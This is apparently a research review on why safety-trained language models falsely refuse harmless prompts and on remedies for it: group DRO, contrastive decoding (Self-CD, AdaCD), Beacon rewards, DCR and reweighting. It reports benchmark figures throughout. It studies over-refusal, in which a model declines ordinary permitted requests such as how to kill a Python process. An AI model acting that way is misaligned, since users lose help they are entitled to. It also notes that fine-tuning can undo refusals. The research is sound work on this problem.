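Their own method combines three kinds of robustness. It shifts weight between groups within a limit, perturbs the numerical representation of each prompt, and allows for the possibility that a share ρ of the preference labels is wrong. Allowing for wrong labels stops the margin from growing without limit, and the best margin becomes log((1 − ρ) / ρ), or 2.94 if 5% of the labels may be wrong.

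Jian and Yang tested it on the same emotion data, on preference labels they had deliberately flipped, and on general benchmarks. For the emotion test, a clustering algorithm divided the examples into six groups, whose proportions changed at test time. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of Qwen2.5 0.5B after this change.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 76.15% |
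| Group weights only | 76.76% |
| Prompt perturbation only | 80.43% |
| All three parts | 81.65% |

Group weights alone, which amount to Ramesh and colleagues' method, barely helped against the change they target. With Llama 3.2 1B they made no difference (83.39%, against 83.44% for ordinary DPO). But the groups were clusters found by an algorithm, which may not match the groups on which a model performs poorly, so this is weak evidence against weighting groups that a developer has chosen for a reason.

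Prompt perturbation, the more successful part, is a doubtful choice for refusals. It changes the prompt slightly and keeps the preferred answer, which assumes that similar prompts should get the same answer. "Blow up a balloon" and "blow up a bridge" are similar prompts, but a model should answer the first and refuse the second. Neither paper measured refusals.

### When the harmful group cannot improve

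With preference data, group DRO is likely to keep prioritizing a group whose loss cannot be reduced, because annotators often disagree about how to answer a harmful prompt. Some prefer a flat refusal and others a cautious partial answer.

Suppose annotators prefer the refusal in 80% of comparisons in the harmful group, and nothing in the prompts predicts when they won't. The best a model can do is predict 80% every time, which gives a loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50. In the harmless group, everyone prefers the helpful answer, so the loss, currently 0.30, could fall to almost zero.

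With a step size of 0.5, equal starting weights and no change in the losses, the harmful group has 99.3% of the weight after 50 steps, even though training can't improve its pairs. The harmless loss could rise to 0.49 without affecting the worst-group loss. This could mean that the model gets one in six harmless prompts as badly wrong as the trigger rule does (a loss of 2.94) and the rest right.

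The harmless loss may well rise, because the two groups share a model. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) describes an imbalance in how the gradients from harmful prompts and over-refused harmless prompts interact, which can pull the harmless prompts toward refusal. The proposed remedy removes the part of the harmless prompts' gradients that lies along directions typical of refusal. Group DRO would counter a rise in the harmless loss only once that loss had passed 0.50.

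The table compares some repairs, assuming that the losses stay at 0.50 and 0.30.

| Rule | Long-run weight of the harmless group |
|---|---|
| Minimize the larger loss | Almost 0% |
| Subtract each group's lowest possible loss, then minimize the larger remainder | Almost 100% |
| Minimize the harmless loss while the harmful loss stays below 0.55 | 100% |
| Minimize the larger loss, but keep both weights between 30% and 70% | 30% |

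Subtracting the lowest possible loss leaves 0.00 for the harmful group and 0.30 for the harmless one, so training focuses on the harmless group, which can still improve. This excess loss didn't help with the toy groups, but it can work here because the disagreement is within a single group. The developer has to estimate the lowest possible loss, for example by training a model on the harmful group alone and measuring its loss on new pairs. If the estimate were 0.69 instead of 0.50, a model that guesses at random on harmful prompts would appear to have nothing left to learn. The DPO reference model can't serve as a useful baseline because its margin is always zero. Its loss is therefore 0.693 in every group, and subtracting it doesn't change the difference between the groups.

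A limit on one group's loss is easier to explain, and the developer can choose which group to limit. Capping the harmless loss at 0.10 while minimizing the harmful loss would directly protect borderline prompts. But if the model cannot get below the cap, training never stops pushing down the capped group's loss, and the original problem returns.

Restricting the weights doesn't require an estimate of the floor. Jian and Yang limit how far the weights can move from the groups' shares of the training data. Ramesh and colleagues instead propose a mixture, (1 − χ) times the average of the group losses plus χ times the worst one. With two groups of equal size, the two methods are equivalent, and χ = 0.4 keeps each group's weight between 30% and 70%. Restricting the weights weakens the guarantee for the worst group, and Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

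### Group DRO against later fine-tuning

The closest use of group DRO in safety training addresses a different problem. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on new data can undo its refusals, even if the new data are harmless. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to forget the same safety examples, whatever the new task.

To find vulnerable examples, they fine-tuned a safety-trained model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples and repeatedly tested it on its safety data. They counted an example as vulnerable if the model's answer turned from safe to harmful at least once. They then repeated the safety training from the start, with the examples split into vulnerable and non-vulnerable groups. Their method draws more examples from the group with the higher loss instead of weighting the groups. It also adds a small worst-case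 change to the model's parameters during training to imitate the effect of later fine-tuning.

The table shows how often Llama 7B gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on movie review sentences mixed with 10% harmful examples.

| Safety training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.87% |
| Full method | 20.00% |
| Without groups | 26.42% |
| 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.08% |
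| Groups sampled by inverse size | 28.64% |
| Vulnerable examples only | 29.26% |

About half of the improvement seems to come from the groups and half from the parameter changes. Adjusting the sampling during training also did much better than fixed sampling by group size. Harmful answers fell from 34.51% to 24.82% on average across four fine-tuning tasks, with no loss of task accuracy. The groups found with Llama also worked for Qwen2.5 7B, where harmful answers fell from 33.07% to 22.11%.

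This is good evidence that group DRO can work in safety training, but not that it protects harmless prompts. Both groups contain potentially harmful prompts with safe answers, so training on one group never conflicts with training on the other. Chen, Han and colleagues did not measure false refusals. The model's accuracy on ordinary tasks shows that it doesn't refuse everything, but it could still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

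### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains on both benign and harmful prompts using Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. With eight answers and a reward of either 0 or 1, a model that answers a harmful prompt safely 5% of the time produces a mix of safe and unsafe answers only 34% of the time. The chance of a mix is the same for a harmless prompt that the model refuses 95% of the time.

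The Beacon method deals with this on harmful prompts by also training the model on ready-made safe answers. It then treats benign and harmful prompts differently in two ways.

The first is the reward, which is based on a reward model's scores for each answer's safety, usefulness and honesty. For a harmful prompt, the reward is the safety score alone. For a harmless prompt, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three scores. Suppose a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty, and a helpful answer scores 0.9 on everything. The refusal would get the higher reward if only safety counted, but under the combined rule it gets 0.6 and the helpful answer gets 0.9.

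The second is an anchor, a penalty based on Kullback-Leibler divergence that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to those it gave before safety training. The penalty doesn't apply to harmful prompts, so the model's answers to those can change.

The table gives the false refusals of Qwen3-8B on XSTest with and without these two parts. All versions include the training on safe answers.

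| Version | False refusals |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 14.40% |
| Anchor only | 7.80% |
| Separate rewards only | 6.60% |
| Both | 1.20% |

Each part removed about half of the false refusals, and together they removed nearly all. The version with neither part has a reported average error of 2.36% over four tests. That is too low if XSTest is one of the four, as it is in the main results, because its 14.40% error alone would bring the average to at least 3.6%.

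Beacon cut Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 35.05% to 3.99%. It differed most clearly from the plain algorithm on a distilled 8B version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Plain training raised that model's false refusals from 0.40% to 25.60%, while Beacon left them at 0.40%, but the plain version gave slightly fewer harmful answers on HarmBench (18.77% against 20.93%).

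All four models in the main comparison started with false refusal rates of 1.2% or less, so Beacon prevented new false refusals but had almost no old ones to correct. The anchor would be poorly suited to correcting them because it keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour on harmless prompts, including any refusals. Beacon also has no worst-group rule, and the developer fixes the balance between harmful and harmless prompts in advance. The method therefore can't keep shifting weight to a harmful group that has stopped improving, but it also won't adjust if the model does worse on one kind of harmless prompt than on others.

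### The missing experiment

No published work seems to have tested group-robust preference optimization on harmful and borderline prompts. *Not Safe for All* (2026) applies group DRO, but in a safety system for image generators. Its 12 groups each combine a dialect with a toxic or benign label. It samples equally from every group and smooths each group's loss over time. Both steps would also be sensible for a group of 25 prompts.

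Wu and colleagues come closest to protecting both kinds of prompt in a model that writes answers, though they used supervised fine-tuning rather than preference pairs. One of their methods pushes harmful and harmless requests toward opposite target scores. For Qwen2.5 7B, it raised refusals of reworded harmful requests from 22.1% to 46.7% while false refusals on OR-Bench fell. Their other method, two rounds of fine-tuning, raised refusals of harmful requests to 63.7% but also raised false refusals from 25.7% to 56.0%. Including both kinds of prompt did not by itself prevent false refusals, which reached 65.6% after fine-tuning on harmful requests alone and 72.7% when ordinary harmless requests were added.

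Preference training can improve results on both benign and harmful prompts. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports that longer training with its W-DOOR method reduced both false refusals and the success of attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer.

A direct test would need harmful and harmless prompts with the same triggers, divided into four groups. It should compare group-robust DPO with ordinary DPO that samples the four groups equally, since simple balancing did about as well as group DRO on several classifier datasets. It should also report the refusal rate in each group, because the DPO loss measures only how far the model has moved from its reference.

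## Can a refusal shortcut be subtracted when the model generates text?

Preference training, like the other remedies, changes the model's parameters. A developer can also leave the parameters unchanged and correct the model's next-token probabilities during generation. If a shortcut causes part of a refusal, and that part can be measured with a second set of probabilities, the developer can subtract it.

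### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding chooses each token by comparing two output distributions and subtracting what one of them overstates. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used it to make generated stories and articles less repetitive. They compared a language model with 13 billion parameters (the expert) with one of 125 million (the amateur), and scored each token by

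log *p*(expert) − log *p*(amateur)

Small models repeat themselves even more than large ones, so repetitive tokens get low scores.

Subtraction alone causes two kinds of error. After "unic", both models give nearly all their probability to the rest of "unicorn", so the right token scores close to zero. A nonsense token can score very high if the amateur gives it an even lower probability than the expert does. In one example, "NetMessage" had an expert probability of three in a billion but outscored every sensible continuation. Li and colleagues therefore consider only tokens whose expert probability is at least a tenth of the highest.

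### Subtracting the effect of a safety prompt

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to false refusals. Their method, Self-Contrastive Decoding (Self-CD), compares a model with itself. It runs the model on the same question with and without a system prompt that stresses safety. If *z*(safe) and *z*(plain) are the two sets of next-token scores, the new distribution is

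softmax(*z*(safe) − α (*z*(safe) − *z*(plain)))

The paper calls these quantities probability distributions, but the use of a softmax implies that they are scores such as log-probabilities. The difference between them is positive for tokens whose scores the safety prompt raises, such as "Sorry". The method subtracts α times this difference. With α = 1, the result is the model without the safety prompt. At the recommended value of 2.5, the method subtracts a further 1.5 times the prompt's effect from that model's scores.

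Shi and colleagues had reason to think that this effect is related to the shortcut. They measured how strongly single words influenced two models classifying questions as safe or unsafe. "Kill" had about the same influence in a question about a person as in one about a Python process, and a safety prompt increased the influence of such words. But the safety prompt might also increase other things.

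### The relation to a product of experts

Subtracting log-probabilities is the same as dividing probabilities. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used this to make generated text less toxic, and wrote it as a product of experts:

*P* × (*P*⁺ / *P*⁻)^α

Here *P* is the original model, *P*⁺ a model of desirable text and *P*⁻ a model of undesirable text. In Self-CD, the run with the safety prompt serves as both *P* and *P*⁻, and the plain run serves as *P*⁺.

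In product-of-experts training, the shortcut-only model accounts for the shortcut so that the main model doesn't have to learn it. By the time a deployed model generates text, it has already learned the shortcut, so the developer divides the shortcut out of the model's output probabilities. Using two similar models helps because the ordinary language they share cancels when one model's probabilities are divided by the other's. With both a toxic and a non-toxic model, Liu and colleagues cut the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 attempts from 52% to 13%. With the toxic model alone, the chance was 19% and the text was much less fluent.

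Suppose that a model's log-odds of refusal are the sum of a content part *c* and a shortcut part *s*. Subtracting *s* would leave *c*, but Self-CD has to estimate *s* from the effect of the safety prompt. If the prompt adds *k* times the shortcut part, the log-odds after subtraction are

*c* + (1 + *k*)*s* − α*ks*

The shortcut cancels exactly when α = 1 + 1/*k*. For α = 2.5, this means the safety prompt must strengthen the shortcut by two thirds. If the prompt strengthens it less, some of the shortcut remains, and if it strengthens it more, the model starts to treat alarming words as a sign that a prompt is harmless. The best α therefore depends on the model and the safety prompt.

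Suppose the first token of the answer is either "Sorry" or "Sure". "Blow up" adds 2.89 to the log-odds of "Sorry", as in the toy dataset. "A bridge" adds 2.00, and "a balloon" subtracts only 1.50 because the model has learned too little from it.

| Prompt | What the safety prompt strengthens | Log-odds, plain | Log-odds, safety prompt | Log-odds after subtraction | Refusal, plain | Refusal after subtraction |
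|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blow up a balloon" | Trigger | 1.39 | 3.32 | −1.50 | 80% | 18% |
| "Blow up a bridge" | Trigger | 4.89 | 6.82 | 2.00 | 99% | 88% |
| "Blow up a bridge" | Trigger and evidence of harm | 4.89 | 7.82 | 0.50 | 99% | 62% |

In the first two rows, the subtraction recovers the content part exactly. The model still becomes less likely to refuse the bridge request, because the trigger was real evidence of harm. In the third row, the safety prompt also adds 1.00 because the target is a bridge. The formula counts this as part of the shortcut and subtracts it 2.5 times. Self-CD would therefore do the most damage to a model that sensibly responds to a safety prompt by becoming more careful about harmful requests in particular.

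In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. The model's most likely first token was "I", at 60.8%, which led to a refusal. "Kill" had a probability of 0.87% and "Sure" 0.41%. Subtracting the effect of the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" raised "Kill" to 90.3% and "Sure" to 9.7%.

Li and colleagues' cut-off would have excluded both words, so Qi and colleagues lowered it from a tenth of the top probability to a hundredth. Without any cut-off, the models often wrote broken text, such as "Airort delays K" in reply to a question about killing time at the airport. Qi and colleagues also see this as a weakness of Self-CD.

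### Results on harmless and harmful prompts

Shi and colleagues tested eight models on XSTest and on OKTest, their own set of 300 harmless questions with alarming words. The table shows refusal rates averaged over the eight models.

| Harmless prompts | With safety prompt | Without safety prompt | Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 37.2% | 21.1% | 4.8% |
| OKTest | 28.2% | 14.4% | 6.6% |

Half of the improvement on XSTest, and almost two thirds on OKTest, came from dropping the safety prompt, which needs no special decoding. The refusal rate also depended on α. Llama 2 7B refused 38.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts at α = 1, 10.0% at 2.5 and 17.2% at 3. Shi and colleagues recommend 2.5 based on this same test, so the XSTest figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat.

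For harmful prompts, they compared answers from four models with and without Self-CD and judged the two sets almost equally harmless. They reported how often each version won the comparison, but not how often it refused. Qi and colleagues later measured refusal rates on newer models and found a clear drop with Self-CD. Their table also includes AdaCD, their own adaptive method.

| Model | Harmless refused, default | Self-CD | AdaCD | Harmful refused, default | Self-CD | AdaCD |
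|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 19.9% | 16.6% | 99.3% | 91.5% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.2% | 36.5% | 33.0% | 99.7% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.8% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 99.4% | 93.4% | 99.7% |

With Self-CD, the models failed to refuse 5–9% of the harmful prompts, up from less than 1%. Generation also took about twice as long, since every token requires two runs of the model. On general questions, GPT-4's average rating fell from 4.43 to 3.88 out of 5, mainly because the answers were less helpful and less detailed.

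At each token, AdaCD either adds to the probability of refusal tokens or subtracts from it. It adds if the model's top choice is the same with and without the refusal prompt and the model is almost as confident in that choice without the prompt as with it. Otherwise, it subtracts. This assumes that models are more confident when they refuse harmful prompts than when they refuse harmless ones, which is not always true. Llama 3 with AdaCD still refused 31% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. Applying the method only to the first ten tokens kept the extra running time to 2–5%.

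Switching between adding and subtracting explains only part of the improvement in safety. When Qi and colleagues always subtracted, the three models refused 97.5% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 93.1% for Self-CD and 99.6% for AdaCD. They also refused fewer harmless prompts than with AdaCD (14.8% against 19.2%). The new system prompt may be one reason for the gain over Self-CD. An instruction to refuse everything should affect harmful and harmless prompts more equally than an instruction to be safe, so subtracting its effect should remove less real evidence of harm.

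### Subtracting only the direct effect of a word

A more selective method would remove a trigger word's direct effect but keep its meaning in context. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, tried this with a toxicity classifier. One small network makes predictions from the whole tweet, a second from its listed trigger words alone, and a third from a combination of the two. Training improves all three predictions and a joint score computed from them, but the trigger-only network's loss does not update the shared text encoder.

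At prediction time, the classifier computes the joint score twice. The second time, it replaces the outputs of the other two networks with constants, so the score depends only on the triggers. It then subtracts the second score from the first. Because the classifier multiplies the networks' outputs, this subtraction is not equivalent to discarding the trigger-only network, which is what a product of experts does. The two would be equivalent if the joint score were a plain sum.

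The researchers used the same tweets as Zhou and colleagues. With RoBERTa-base, false positives on identity words fell from 8.4% to 2.9%, while the overall F1 score barely changed (from 91.7 to 91.9). The learned-mixin reduced these false positives only to 6.4% and lowered accuracy by about two points. On handwritten sentences unlike the training data, the F1 score rose from 81.8 to 86.1. As with other methods, false positives on swear words were harder to reduce, falling only from 63.4% to 57.2%.

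The method lost some useful evidence. When Lu and colleagues added it to RoBERTa-large trained on filtered tweets, false positives on identity words fell from 8.2% to 3.8%, but the F1 score on those tweets also fell, from 90.2 to 86.4. The classifier must therefore have missed more toxic tweets. The method also depends on a list of triggers, and the researchers warn that an incomplete list could create new biases. To apply it to refusals, a developer would have to train the extra networks, so unlike Self-CD, it could not directly correct a finished chat model.

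### Comparisons with training

Training-time remedies have mostly done better than Self-CD. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Self-CD with supervised fine-tuning and with their own method, ACTOR. ACTOR fine-tunes a single layer to move the model's activations away from refusal for harmless prompts and toward refusal for harmful ones.

| Model | Remedy | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused |
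|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 61.5% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Self-CD | 82.6% | 95.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 99.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | ACTOR | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 7B | None | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 7B | Self-CD | 75.6% | 87.1% |
| Gemma 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 72.5% | 94.2% |
| Gemma 7B | ACTOR | 77.0% | 92.5% |

Self-CD answered slightly more harmless prompts than supervised fine-tuning but refused fewer harmful ones. The comparison favours the two trained methods, fine-tuning and ACTOR, because their training data included 25 prompts from each of the five harmless test sets except OKTest. On OKTest, the three methods' scores for Llama 2 were much closer, at 92.0% for Self-CD, 90.7% for fine-tuning and 93.7% for ACTOR.

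A newer comparison, in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to Self-CD. It includes DCR, which Lu and colleagues proposed in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. DCR adds a stage before safety training in which the model learns to separate harmful prompts from harmless prompts that look similar. The table reports the average score on five tests with harmless prompts, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

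| Model | Remedy | Harmless prompts | Safety | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 71% | 95% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DCR | 89% | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Self-CD | 85% | 94% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 80% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | DCR | 91% | 91% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | Self-CD | 77% | 82% | 56% |

On Llama 3, Self-CD did worse than ordinary safety fine-tuning on all three measures. On Qwen2.5, it prevented many false refusals and scored only one point lower on safety than ordinary safety fine-tuning, but 14 points lower on MMLU. A fixed subtraction also changes answers to exam questions, where there is no refusal to correct.

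Developers can combine subtraction with better training data. Kim and Kim applied their own implementation of Self-CD to the versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on different kinds of safety answers.

| Safety answers in training | XSTest harmless prompts answered | With Self-CD | AdvBench harmful prompts answered | With Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 50% | 2% | 4% |
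| Reasons only | 71% | 80% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 86% | 4% | 8% |

Adding Self-CD to the first version raised compliance with harmless prompts by 11 points, about a third of the gain from removing the refusal sentence in training. Self-CD also helped the version trained without that sentence, but it doubled the share of harmful AdvBench prompts that each version answered.

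## Why have these methods rarely been used for refusal training?

Safety researchers often describe false refusals as shortcut learning, yet they rarely use the methods that other researchers developed to counter shortcuts in text classifiers. The most likely reason is that developers write much of their own safety data and can fix it directly. There is also evidence that reweighting mostly changes how often a model refuses, without helping it distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

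### What a search found

Eight searches of the preprint server arXiv covered group DRO, products of experts, weights for hard or individual examples, triggers and shortcuts. They found no paper that uses group DRO or a product of experts against false refusals. The searches did not include confidence regularization by name or cover sites other than arXiv, so they could have missed a use. Companies may also use such methods without publishing them. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the abbreviation "DRO", but for a way of optimizing a safety prompt.

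Example weights are the exception. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, used them directly against false refusals. Their safety training pushes a model's internal representations of harmful answers away from their original position. They suspected that this also drags harmless lookalikes toward refusal, so they gave less weight to harmful examples that resemble borderline prompts. Within each batch, the weights are

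softmax(−similarity / *T*)

Here the similarity is between a harmful example and the average borderline prompt, and a higher *T* makes the weights more equal. Like the 1 − *b* scheme, this method gives little weight to harmful prompts with a trigger, but it lacks that scheme's extra weight on harmless prompts with one.

| Model | Weights | Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | Successful attacks, HarmBench | False refusals, PHTest | False refusals, OR-Bench | False refusals, FalseReject |
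|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Equal | 6.4% | 11.7% | 17.7% | 74.7% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | By similarity | 12.9% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 54.6% | 31.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Equal | 4.2% | 11.3% | 19.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Mistral 7B | By similarity | 9.6% | 26.3% | 13.3% | 30.4% | 22.3% |

False refusals fell on every test, but attacks on Mistral succeeded more than twice as often. Some of this may come from how the loss is scaled rather than from which examples lost weight. The weights in a batch already add up to one, but the loss as printed also divides by the batch size. With batches of four, this shrinks the whole term for harmful examples to about a quarter.

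The effect of *T* is also hard to explain by the weights. If two harmful examples differ by 0.3 in similarity, one gets 1.16 times the other's weight at *T* = 2 and 1.08 times at *T* = 4. Yet Llama refused 55% of the OR-Bench prompts at *T* = 2 and 70% at *T* = 4.

Other papers come close to using these methods for refusal training. *GRAIT* (2025) weights examples to reduce a different kind of over-refusal, in which a model that has learned to answer "I don't know" also does so on questions it could answer. Gupta and colleagues select hard examples, but mainly to stop attacks. Wu and colleagues cite group DRO as related work but use their consistency and anchor losses.

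### Reasons for the neglect

Few researchers say why they passed over these methods, so most explanations are inferences from what they did.

The best-supported explanation is that developers can add prompts to the training data instead. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu and colleagues looked for trigger words by masking each token of a harmful prompt and measuring how much the probability of refusal changed. They could have used these words to build a shortcut-only model, but they had GPT-4o write harmless prompts containing them instead. They explicitly rejected one remedy used for classifiers, masking trigger words during training, because they said it would break a prompt's grammar and meaning.

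The new prompts accounted for most of the reduction in false refusals. Reinforcement learning for safety raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average false refusal rate on three tests from 1.7% to 74.3%. With the full method the rate was 31.0%, but with the new prompts removed it was 70.0%. Finding the right words mattered less. In supervised fine-tuning, the new prompts lowered the rate from 48.7% to 28.0% when the words were selected by masking and to 35.3% when they were selected at random, though the random words weakened the model's defences more.

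Developers can also intervene after training. Wang and colleagues blame refusals of harmless prompts on violent verbs that occur mostly with refusals in the training data, but they trace the failure to attention heads that attend to these verbs instead of the nouns around them. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tests adding an instruction to ignore a particular word, which requires no access to the model's parameters. The remedies that helped most with harmless prompts could also weaken refusals of harmful ones, though less so in newer Llama models.

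A lack of group labels is a weaker explanation, and only an inference. A program can search for triggers, and researchers often know which prompts are borderline because they collected them as borderline examples. For example, Chen fine-tuned models on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary harmless ones and 100 borderline ones. These three sets could serve as groups, although they don't separate harmful prompts with triggers from those without.

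The mixed record of debiasing in classifiers may have discouraged people, especially the toxicity results, where reducing one kind of error often increased another. *Guide the Learner* (2023) also warns that a product of experts can undermine helpful training examples that don't contain the shortcut. But there is little sign that safety researchers studied this record and rejected the methods. Chen notes that work on false refusals has rarely considered how imbalanced training data shift a classifier's decision boundary, which suggests that many researchers come from a different field.

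Unequal costs are a better reason to avoid group DRO in its basic form. Zhang, Chen and colleagues score a model by

λ × attack success rate + (1 − λ) × false refusal rate

They recommend a λ of 0.7 to 0.9 for uses such as healthcare, 0.5 for general conversation and 0.3 to 0.5 for coding and creative tools. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, λ = 0.9 favours refusing whenever the chance of harm exceeds 10%, and λ = 0.3 whenever it exceeds 70%. Group DRO pushes the groups' losses toward equality, which would suit these developers only by coincidence. Researchers document that some errors matter more than others, but this doesn't prove that they avoided group DRO for that reason. A developer could also account for the difference by multiplying each group's loss by a constant.

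Disputed labels affect every method that divides prompts into harmful and harmless. *Safety for Whom?* defines the harmful set by the deployer's policy, so the same political prompt can belong to different groups in different products. False refusals tend to occur near the boundary between the groups, where relabelling is most likely. The results are also difficult to measure. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses a list of refusal phrases followed by human review, because a model acting as judge might itself refuse to assess an alarming but harmless prompt. Both problems also arise when developers add data, so they don't explain why developers prefer that to reweighting.

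### Refusals that rise and fall together

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (March 2026) gives a more technical reason to doubt reweighting. Lu and colleagues argue that refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts that sound alarming rise and fall together because the two kinds of prompt have similar gradients. A gradient shows how each parameter would have to change to make a given answer more likely. If two prompts have similar gradients, teaching the model to refuse one also teaches it to refuse the other.

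For a model that can only refuse or comply, a training step on prompt *b* changes the log-odds of refusal on prompt *a* by about

η × *K*(*a*, *b*) × *w* × push

Here η is the learning rate, *w* is the weight of prompt *b*, and the push is the gap between *b*'s label and the predicted probability. The similarity *K* is the inner product of the two prompts' gradients.

This similarity between harmful and alarming prompts stayed high throughout ordinary safety training, so Lu and colleagues trace it to pretraining. But they measured it on only 25 prompts of each kind. The harmful and alarming prompts came from XSTest, which gives them shared vocabulary by design, so typical safety data may show less similarity. Some of the effect also reached ordinary prompts. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing them rose to about 10% during early and middle training.

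### Would reweighting separate the two?

Suppose one prompt is harmful and the other is a harmless lookalike. Each has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the model is initially equally likely to refuse or answer either one. The table shows the effect of one training step on the pair, leaving out the learning rate. Positive numbers are changes toward refusal.

| Similarity | Weight, harmful | Weight, lookalike | Change, harmful | Change, lookalike | Gap gained |
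|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | −0.40 | −0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

When the similarity is 0.9, changing the weights mostly moves the log-odds of refusing both prompts in the same direction. Doubling the lookalike's weight adds 0.05 to the gap but lowers the log-odds of refusing the harmful prompt by 0.45. With equal weights, reducing the similarity to 0.5 makes the gap grow five times as fast. Training for more steps can still separate similar prompts if the data include both kinds, because the updates continue until the model fits both.

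Chen tested the simplest form of reweighting on Llama 2 7B by lowering the weight of all harmful examples. Chen also tested gradient projection, the part of Chen's method that changes the gradients of borderline prompts. The second column shows the average result on five tests with harmless prompts, and the last two columns show the share of safe responses to two sets of harmful prompts.

| Training | Harmless prompts answered | Safe responses, JailbreakBench | Safe responses, four older tests |
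|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 96% | 97.9% |
| Harmful weight 0.75 | 86.9% | 91% | 93.6% |
| Harmful weight 0.5 | 87.5% | 86% | 87.8% |
| Gradient projection | 87.4% | 95% | 98.1% |

Halving the weight of the harmful examples gained 2 points on harmless prompts and lost about 10 on harmful ones. Projection gained about as much with almost no loss of safety, so it was possible to separate harmful from harmless prompts better, and the lower weight had mainly made the model refuse less often overall. Chen gives this loss of safety as a reason for leaving the harmful examples at full weight, one of the few documented reasons for rejecting a form of reweighting.

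The experiment is weaker evidence about weights that differ between harmful prompts. *GRAIT* gives more weight to an example of admitting ignorance if its gradient is more similar to those of justified admissions than to those of unjustified ones. A safety version would favour harmful prompts that teach the model to refuse while least increasing its refusals of borderline prompts. In the toy dataset, those prompts would probably be the 50 harmful ones without a trigger, which the 1 − *b* scheme also favours.

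### Contrastive refinement

Lu and colleagues' method, DCR, is meant to reduce the similarity before ordinary safety fine-tuning begins. It applies a contrastive loss to a middle layer of the model and keeps the later layers frozen. The loss pulls together the model's internal representations of prompts of the same kind and pushes those of harmful and harmless prompts apart. It uses 500 harmful prompts and the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest.

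The table compares DCR with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with a version that adds the XSTest prompts and helpful answers to the fine-tuning data. The figures for harmless prompts are averages over four tests. They leave out XSTest because the models were trained on it.

| Model | Harmless answered, ordinary | With XSTest prompts | DCR | Safe responses, ordinary | With XSTest prompts | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
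| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77.5% | 77.5% | 88.3% | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 77.5% | 88.0% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.8% | 81.8% | 91.5% | 93% | 91% | 91% |

DCR raised compliance with harmless prompts by 10 to 16 points and changed safety little in the two larger models. After the contrastive stage, the measured similarity between harmful and alarming prompts was also much lower, which supports the explanation. General ability declined somewhat, with Llama's score on a science question test falling from 45% to 39%.

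The comparison puts added data at some disadvantage. The 250 XSTest prompts made up at most about 1% of the fine-tuning mix, whereas the contrastive stage sampled the two kinds of prompt evenly. Lu and colleagues did not try giving the XSTest prompts more weight, which would have been the obvious test of reweighting.

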